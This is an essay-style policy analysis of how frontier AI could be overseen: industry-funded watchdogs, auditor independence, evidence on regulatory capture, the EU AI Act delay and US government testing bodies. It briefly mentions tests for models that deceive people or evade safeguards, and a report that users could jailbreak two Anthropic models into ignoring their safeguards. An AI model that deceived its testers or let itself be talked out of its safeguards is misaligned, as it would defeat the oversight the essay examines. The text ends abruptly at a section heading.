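After a gas leak killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India in 1984, American chemical manufacturers adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared the pollution of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996 and found that members improved more slowly. At the time, nobody outside the companies checked whether they followed the code, and the trade association did not expel those that ignored it.

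Like the nuclear utilities, AI companies would all face stricter rules after a disaster at one of them. But they compete fiercely for customers and staff, so they have more reason than the utilities to hide weaknesses from each other. An industry-funded AI watchdog would therefore need either the power to impose sanctions or a government regulator ready to act on its findings.

### The proposals of July 2026

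Hassabis set out his plan on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A new standards body would set benchmarks, and any model scoring above a threshold would count as a frontier model. Developers would voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or evading its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, which would give the body gatekeeping power like the FDA's.

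Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first it would write tests in consultation with the companies, and later it would develop secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

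The government plan had similar aims. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The new regulator would report to the SEC. Silicon Valley and Wall Street, which feared AI-assisted hacking, would have a larger role in setting the standards. The report did not specify who would pay or what the tests would cover.

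Companies had reason to welcome such a body that summer. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its two best models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's proposal. The industry might therefore defend the new body against the White House, much as vaccine makers defended the FDA's standards in 2020. That support would probably weaken the first time the body tried to delay a company's model.

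### How far from the president?

A private body would be somewhat independent of the president. He doesn't appoint FINRA's governors or hire its staff, and he can't cut its budget. An official who wanted to spare a favoured company would have to persuade people who don't work for him.

That distance is much smaller when the body uses its legal power, because private regulators get that power from a government agency. The president can now dismiss SEC commissioners at will, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. If courts apply the 2024 FINRA ruling to AI, a developer could ask the SEC to review the body's decision to block its model before the block took effect. Officials the president can fire would then have the final word on the most important cases.

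The choice of supervising agency matters too. A 2005 law lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversee a private body that writes reliability rules for the electricity grid, so Fortune (2026) is too narrow in reporting that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Congress could create a similar arrangement for AI under an agency with more technical knowledge than the SEC. Gadinis's September essay for Fortune, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), described the Treasury's version as reporting to a Treasury official instead of the SEC, which would put it even closer to the White House.

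The body would depend on its funders more than FINRA does. FINRA has thousands of members, and no single firm can do much damage by complaining about its fees. A frontier AI body might have six. If they paid equal shares and one left, the body would lose a sixth of its budget and its access to that company's models. Brokers can't threaten to leave FINRA because membership is compulsory, but participation in Hassabis's plan would be voluntary at first. Offending a member would therefore be riskiest in the body's early years, when it was hiring staff and deciding what its tests should measure.

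### Five questions the proposals left open

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, thought a FINRA-style body could work but that five questions would decide whether the public trusted it:

- How can it be independent if AI companies pay for it?
- Who may see findings that are themselves national security secrets, such as a model's ability to break into military networks?
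- Why would other governments accept an American, industry-funded body, and why would the public, if it ignored jobs, privacy and inequality?
- Will it have a guaranteed right to examine models, and where will it find people able to test them?
- Can anyone yet measure whether a frontier model is safe?

They warned that FINRA's public majority only partly protects its independence. Public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time, and the board's attention can drift away from the public, a process they called "composition drift". They also noted that companies currently decide for each release what an outside tester may see, under non-disclosure agreements.

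Their solution divides the work so that companies do not pay for the decisions that most affect them. Money from neutral sources would fund the standards that define a "safe" or properly "tested" model. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Public-interest institutions would run the tests, such as the research organisation RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Companies would have to promise money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

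The weak point is the neutral funding, for which Nguyen and colleagues did not name a source. If the government supplied it, politicians would regain the control over the budget that a private body was meant to escape. Charitable foundations could pay, but some of the largest donors to AI safety work made their fortunes in technology. A compulsory levy, with the amount fixed in law, would be more dependable. American public companies already pay one to fund their accounting standards.

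### Lessons from accounting

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks accounting is a better model than FINRA. He argues that AI companies already publish safety frameworks and describe their tests, but no independent party checks that they did what they promised. He proposes a private board to write the standard that companies must meet, and independent auditors to check each company against it. No federal official would run the board, so the president could not take it over by firing its head.

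His model is the body that writes international accounting standards. The accounting profession founded it in 1973, and for 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC refused to recognise its rules until it changed. In 2001 the board that writes the standards separated from the industry that paid for it. Members became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

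This is good evidence that a private body can begin as an industry club and become more independent if a government agency with something to offer insists on it. The SEC could offer access to the world's largest capital market. An AI standards board would need a comparable incentive behind it, such as a rule that federal agencies buy only from developers that meet its standards.

The board that writes American accounting standards shows the limits of the design. During the financial crisis, banks complained that its rules made them report large losses on mortgage investments that few people wanted to buy. In March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told the board's chairman to change the rules quickly or Congress would do it for him. The board relaxed them three weeks later. Some economists agreed that prices in panicked markets were misleading, so the change may have been reasonable,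 but the timing suggests that the board gave way to pressure. The banks got what they wanted through politicians, although neither group controlled the board.

Good standards also do little if the auditors are weak. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had let pass. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, such as consulting. Congress responded to the collapse in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them. The board is nominally private, but the SEC appoints its members and can remove them. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021, and his successor resigned in 2025 at the SEC's request, both within months of a new president taking office. A private inspector of AI auditors would need better protection from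 political pressure.

### Who should pay the inspector?

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings, but the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. Moody's changed first, in 1970, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Between those years, the two agencies rated the same corporate bonds under different payment systems.

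John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) used this gap as a natural experiment in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* They compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, using Moody's rating as the benchmark for each bond's quality. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After 1974, when borrowers paid both agencies, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from a generous rating, because the borrower was likely to pay large fees or had weaker credit.

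A general change in the economy is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it would have affected Moody's ratings too. The study shows that payment by borrowers made ratings more favourable, but not that S&P's earlier ratings were more accurate, since an agency paid by investors might be too harsh. However, the more favourable ratings were concentrated in bonds with the largest expected fees, which suggests that S&P was responding to money.

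A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

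- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured some of the same chimneys again, soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as complying when it was not. Many auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from choosing more honest people. The plants also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts.

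Because the changes were made together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. It is still the strongest evidence available that an inspector's honesty depends on who chooses and pays them. It also shows that honest inspection can change how plants behave, although these plants faced a regulator that could shut them down.

### The auditors AI companies will hire

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board that receives the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball,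 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the signatories announced no way of enforcing it.

In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

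A developer that hires its own auditor chooses who audits it and presumably pays the bill, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. But Gujarat's auditors reported to the state, whereas auditors under the accord report to a committee of the company's directors. Gujarat's plants were also legally required to be audited. A board committee is a better overseer than the chief executive, and American companies use one to choose their financial auditors. But financial auditors also answer to a public inspectorate and can lose their licence, and investors can sue them.

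The accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help a developer design its safety controls and then certify them. It could also agree to examine only some risks, and customers might take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. The gap Desai describes is real, though she runs a company that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter rules on who may do the work.

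California has begun to fill part of this gap. In September it passed laws that create a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The registry does not have to be fully running until 1 January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*), and the laws have not yet led to an audit of any model. Another bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

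A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but the auditors in Gujarat were also approved by the authorities. If developers can choose any auditor on the registry, auditors will know that a harsh report could lose them the next contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a central organisation to accredit evaluators and handle their funding. Developers could pay into this organisation and let it assign the auditors. This would copy the two changes in Gujarat that are easiest to transfer.

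Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy, because few organisations can test a frontier model and developers would not want a tester that also worked for a rival to see their secrets. Repeat measurement would be harder still. An engineer can show that a chimney reading was false by putting a probe into the same chimney. A second team could rerun an auditor's tests on the same version of a model and catch any results that had been invented or left out, but it would not catch a dangerous ability that the tests themselves missed.

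## How AI companies influence those who oversee them

An AI developer that hires its own auditor has obvious influence over that auditor. To influence governments, the developer has to rely on lobbyists, campaign money, job offers and its knowledge of its own systems. Accusations of capture are common in AI policy, but some come from companies that would gain from weaker rules.

### What interviews and news stories can prove

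For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 to find out which methods companies use to influence policy. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

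| Channel | Interviews naming it | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | Telling officials that regulation would lose America an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby officials directly | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies shape the research that officials rely on | Funding laboratories, or working with academics who lack computing power |
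| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones | OpenAI published less about its GPT-4 model than about earlier ones |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak or missing rules. Only three discussed the outcome Stigler would have expected, in which companies use regulation to shut out competitors, and one of those three thought such barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. To prove capture, someone has to identify the public interest that a policy went against, and the experts would not have agreed on one because they named 14 different goals for regulating AI.

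In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", and searched for them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves. They found 249 instances of these patterns. Many were attempts to shape public debate, and others involved companies breaking or straining existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

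Two people coded each article separately. They agreed fully on the patterns in 21 articles, partly in 44 and not at all in 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection but 3 per cent of the Reuters reports, so the totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. The list also counts a company's public complaint about unfair rules as a pattern of capture, even if the complaint is justified. Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot show whether any of these patterns changed a regulation, though they still call capture an emergency.

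Interviews can uncover dinners and private meetings that no reporter hears about, but they record impressions. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting show that nearly every expert thought it important after seeing it on a list, but they don't measure how much it achieved. Anyone can check how researchers coded a news story, but news stories miss whatever companies manage to hide. The two studies are good evidence that companies use these channels, but they cannot meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires evidence that the industry's efforts changed a particular policy. Wei and colleagues themselves warn against saying that companies have already captured American AI policy.

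### What keeps an official honest

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Laffont and Tirole worked out when an official would hide damaging facts for a firm. In their model, the firm knows something that the legislature does not, and a regulator sometimes finds proof of it. The regulator can hide the proof but cannot forge it.

Suppose the firm would lose an amount Δ if the regulator reported the proof. The firm would then give up anything up to Δ to keep it secret. But favours are an inefficient way to pay someone. The firm has to avoid the law, and a job offer or a consulting contract is worth less to the official than it costs the firm. Only a share *k* of the favour's value reaches the official, so the firm's best offer is worth *k*Δ. The official stays honest if the reward for reporting is at least that much:

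reward for reporting ≥ *k*Δ

In an invented example, a government tester finds that a new AI model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the tester reports this, the company will have to delay the release by three months and lose $400 million in profit. The company cannot hand over cash, but it can hint at a well-paid job. It would spend up to $400 million on such a favour, so if 1 per cent of the favour's value reaches the tester, the best offer is worth $4 million to the tester. If the tester values reporting at $500,000, counting promotion, reputation and a clear conscience, then in the capture model the tester keeps quiet.

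The legislature could pay the tester $4 million for each danger reported. It could also make the tester's silence less valuable to the company by having a second team test the same model. If that team has an even chance of reporting the danger, the first tester's silence saves the company only $200 million on average.

| Change to the rules | Company's stake (Δ) | Share reaching the tester (*k*) | Chance that a second team reports | Reward needed |
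|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | 1% | 0 | $4 million |
| The company may sell a restricted version during the delay | $40 million | 1% | 0 | $0.4 million |
| Testers may not work for developers for two years | $400 million | 0.2% | 0 | $0.8 million |
| A second team tests the model | $400 million | 1% | 50% | $2 million |
| Both the job ban and the second team | $400 million | 0.2% | 50% | $0.4 million |

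With a reward of $500,000, neither the job ban nor the second team works alone, but the two work together because their effects multiply. Letting the company sell a restricted version works on its own, as long as the restrictions hold.

Laffont and Tirole concluded that legislatures should respond to the threat of capture by reducing firms' stakes in what the regulator decides. In their setting, which resembles a public utility, the firm would keep less of the money it saves by cutting costs, so it would have less reason to cut them. The AI version also has a drawback, since some harmless customers would have to wait for the full model. Large rewards for reporting could also do harm. Laffont and Tirole assume that officials cannot invent evidence, but AI test results often need interpretation, and a tester with a bonus at stake might exaggerate.

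Politicians can also reduce what testers gain from reporting. If testers expect to lose their jobs for embarrassing a company that the White House favours, they may gain nothing overall by reporting, and the company need not offer them anything for their silence. Protection from dismissal can therefore help officials resist industry as well as politicians, but it would also protect a tester who had accepted the company's offer.

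The model also starts with an official who has already found the proof, but better incentives do little to help officials who cannot get the evidence. Key FAA engineers never had the facts about the 737 MAX's software, and CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, depends on companies for access to unreleased models.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

The most obvious favour a company can do an official is to hire them later. The experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues disagreed about how much this "revolving door" already mattered in AI. Several expected it to matter more once there were rules to enforce, because companies would want to hire the few people who had written them. One recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to Microsoft as a policy executive. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives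 at the first of Schumer's forums on AI, though this may have had nothing to do with the hire.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied American patent examiners, some of whom leave for law firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality. Friendship with one firm would not easily explain generosity towards several possible employers, so the examiners seem to have been thinking of their careers.

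In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher while in government, for instance in the damages they recovered, though those based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

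The difference probably comes from what each official can show an employer. Patent examiners work alone, and a law firm gains nothing from a refusal, however well argued. SEC trial lawyers work in public against firms that may later hire them, and those firms want lawyers who can win.

An AI tester is somewhere between the two. Developers employ people to break their own models, so finding a serious flaw demonstrates a tester's skill to potential employers. But many test reports are confidential, and the company that reads them would lose most if they became public. A tester could impress the company by finding a flaw, then please it by describing the flaw mildly to everyone else. Publishing the reports, with dangerous details removed, would make the tester's position more like the SEC lawyer's.

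Banning officials from later jobs in the industry would also remove a motive for excellent work and discourage experts from joining the government. A narrower rule, covering only jobs with companies whose models the official had recently tested, would lessen both problems.

### Lobbyists, elections and public comments

Companies can also lobby the legislators who decide a regulator's powers and budget. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the government watchdog group POGO. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company. Fortune (2026) calculated that six companies employed 307 lobbyists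 in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

These sums are small compared with what the companies have at stake. That fits Laffont and Tirole's model, in which firms are limited less by their own budgets than by how little of their spending can benefit an official. Lobbying records can show that a company contacted the Commerce Department about export controls, but not whether officials changed their minds.

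The companies also want different things. Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the second quarter and included AI safety standards among its main lobbying subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It has also paid for campaigning in favour of stricter rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for safer AI, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

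In the 2026 midterm elections, two networks of super PACs took opposing sides on AI regulation. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future, which raised much of its money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company, aimed to block state rules on AI and punish legislators who promoted them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which favours tighter rules, received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

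The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to calculations from official records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost. The networks pulled back as polls showed growing public anger about data centres and jobs, and by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone on contested general election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs had backed lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate who was their largest general election bet. Meta had separately set aside $65 million for state elections, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

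The money may have had an effect despite the November defeats. A state legislator considering an AI bill will have noticed what happened to Bores, even if he lost for other reasons. Dal Bó and Di Tella modelled this sort of threat, which works best on people who never test it. But if voters dislike AI companies this much, politicians also lose support by siding with them, and a regulator that stood up to the companies might find more defenders than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did.

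In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), the newspaper columnist Timothy Carney argues that "capture" is the wrong word for what AI companies are doing, because they are "the father of the regulations" and have no need to capture them. Other industries may also want to write the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, law and the media among the established interests that AI threatens. A regulator that protected lawyers from cheap AI legal advice would also fail the public, even if it were strict with AI developers.

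Before American agencies issue rules under a law, they usually have to publish a proposal and consider public comments. Wendy Wagner warned that companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 comments that people and organisations had submitted on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They checked a language model's work against comments they had coded by hand, then used it to extract every source the comments cited.

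Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so some firms may leave the careful argument to their associations. About half of the comments from businesses cited the company's own work, but other organisations cited their own work just as much. Thirty-eight organisations of various kinds accounted for more than half of all self-citations.

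Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies capturing AI regulators through comments alone. Similarly, only one of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues mentioned companies overloading officials with information. However, a count of citations does not measure companies' most important advantage, which is control over their own unpublished test results. A developer can describe these results without citing anything, or leave them out, and no university can correct the omission. The sample also includes many businesses that do not develop AI. The researchers could not measure whether the comments changed any rule, because many of the proposals have not yet led to one.

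### The delay of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. The law lists some of these uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Others involve AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed postponing both dates as part of a package to simplify digital regulation. The European Parliament and the member states then agreed on December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

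Critics call the European Commission's effort to simplify the AI Act regulatory capture. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission "uncritically adopted" the industry's demand to simplify the Act before it was fully in force. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires more evidence than that.

Anyone who accuses a regulator of being captured first has to state a specific public interest. The EU AI Act offers two, promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Delaying companies' duties under the Act may help the first and harm the second. One workable standard would be that the duties should start as soon as companies can reasonably know how to comply.

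By that standard there was a good case for some delay. Companies were supposed to show compliance mainly by following technical standards, and the European bodies writing those standards had fallen far behind. Several countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. A large company can pay lawyers to guess what a vague duty requires, while a small one may give up on the product, so starting on time could have strengthened the biggest firms. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly that laws written for one new technology tend to entrench incumbents and become outdated, and that general rules on fraud and harm usually serve better. His argument is weaker for a system that wrongly rejects job applicants, because they may never learn why they were rejected.

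The policy moved towards what industry wanted. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. They got a delay of 16 months for the listed uses and a year for products. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in force. Companies that sell or use high-risk systems therefore gained the most, and frontier developers gained less.

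The hardest thing to show is that the companies' efforts caused the change. They certainly intended it, and they had good access. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77 per cent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. When the companies published their letter, a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. However, others were pressing for the same thing. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned that heavy regulation was holding back Europe's economy, some national governments wanted a delay, and the Trump administration was attacking European digital rules. The standards were also late, which would have been a problem even without the letter.

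One interviewed expert suggested in early 2024 that some companies might be deliberately slowing the work of the bodies that write AI standards. If they were, the industry helped create the best argument for its own relief, and the charge of capture would be much stronger. So far this is one person's suspicion, but attendance records and drafts from the standards committees could confirm or refute it, as minutes from 2013 confirmed Boeing's plan to play down MCAS.

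Industry influence probably made the delay more likely and perhaps longer, but nobody has proved capture. Any capture would be weak rather than strong, provided the duties eventually apply. A more independent regulator could not have prevented the delay, because the Parliament and the governments changed their own law. It will be a fairer test of capture if companies ask for another postponement when the standards have been ready since well before December 2027, because they could no longer say that nobody knows how to comply.

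## Government AI testing bodies in the US, Britain and the EU

The EU postponed parts of its AI Act but kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models in force, and the European Commission's AI Office can fine developers that ignore them. The American and British bodies that test the same models cannot fine developers, and they get access to a model before its release only if the developer agrees. A company does not need approval from any of the three to sell a model, as a drug company needs the FDA's for a new drug.

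### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, shortly after an executive order on AI, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement and is not a regulator. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the institute access to new models before and after release. By the end of that year the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1, and published the results.

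President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. No statute protected the institute, but the new administration kept it and changed its purpose. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told it to focus on risks that testers could demonstrate, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. He also wanted it to be the industry's main government contact for testing and to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. This gave the centre a mild version of the double mandate that had caused trouble at the Atomic Energy Commission.

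Companies kept cooperating, and in 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the centre models with few or no safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do for someone who gets past its protections. But in April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, and dropped him within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. A Commerce official instead told The Daily Signal (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026) that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

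The reported objection to Burns was only about Anthropic, though he had worked for OpenAI too. That looks more like political interference than a precaution against capture, although a tester's recent work for a company he will test is a reasonable concern.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while still running the rest of NIST. In November the centre still had no permanent director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

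By then the centre had also mostly stopped publishing its work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts a June Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect. The halt was not complete, as NIST lists items on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, on an earlier Z.ai model, and on a joint test with the British.

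Confidentiality may be an innocent reason why reports on Chinese models were easier to publish, but it cannot explain the whole change. Z.ai releases its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and test them, whereas American developers show the centre unreleased models under agreements that protect their secrets. Yet the centre published results on American models under such agreements in 2024.

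### The June order and the delayed releases

Trump signed the executive order on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft had asked developers for access to their models 90 days in advance, and the final version asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a process for models with advanced hacking skills:

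1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, have 60 days to develop a classified test of these skills.
2. The NSA's director decides how well a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. Developers may ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies.
4. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

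The order's steps for developers are all voluntary, and it rules out using them to create a licence or permit for new models. It also gives nobody a right to sue the government over how officials carry it out.

The order does not mention CAISI and requires the other agencies only to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. Reuters reported in October that CAISI still had a role in testing models before release, but the NSA decides which models qualify. Carpenter argues that politicians tolerate an agency's independence only if it can do something no other body can, and the White House had just shown that it could give the most sensitive testing to another agency.

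Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much blunter tool, export controls, against Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a Thursday to warn that users could "jailbreak" Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, by tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. The government imposed the controls on Friday night, barring foreign nationals from using the models even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, which it did.

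Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, but an administration official said the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Others accused it of failing to "honor" the June order. Officials had already threatened export controls because a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat.

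The government lifted the controls by the end of June, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans, according to the Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). Fable returned with stricter safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models. OpenAI meanwhile delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House asked it to.

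The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody outside the government knows what made these models too dangerous to release, or what would have made them safe enough. It says the government justified the export controls with verbal evidence and no report from experts. It argues that companies that decline a voluntary test can now expect retaliation, so the order has produced "a licensing system in disguise". Cato dislikes the FDA's approval process but thinks this system is worse in some ways, because the FDA works under a statute that sets out procedures and lets Congress oversee them.

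Cato is right that the standard is missing, but it blames the June order for too much. The agencies had until the start of August to develop their test, so Anthropic could not have failed it in June. The government imposed the export controls under separate powers that it would have had without the order. A government can publish who decides, how quickly, on what kind of evidence and how a company can appeal, and still keep the test questions secret. There is a case for secrecy, which Hassabis wanted for some of his standards body's tests.

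Without those rules, outsiders can't tell why the government acted, and it has published nothing that would settle the question. The danger may have been real. Officials may also have been punishing a company they disliked, and one source close to their thinking told Axios that it might simply come down to Anthropic changing its attitude. Or they may have been too ready to believe Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic but also develops competing models.

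### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

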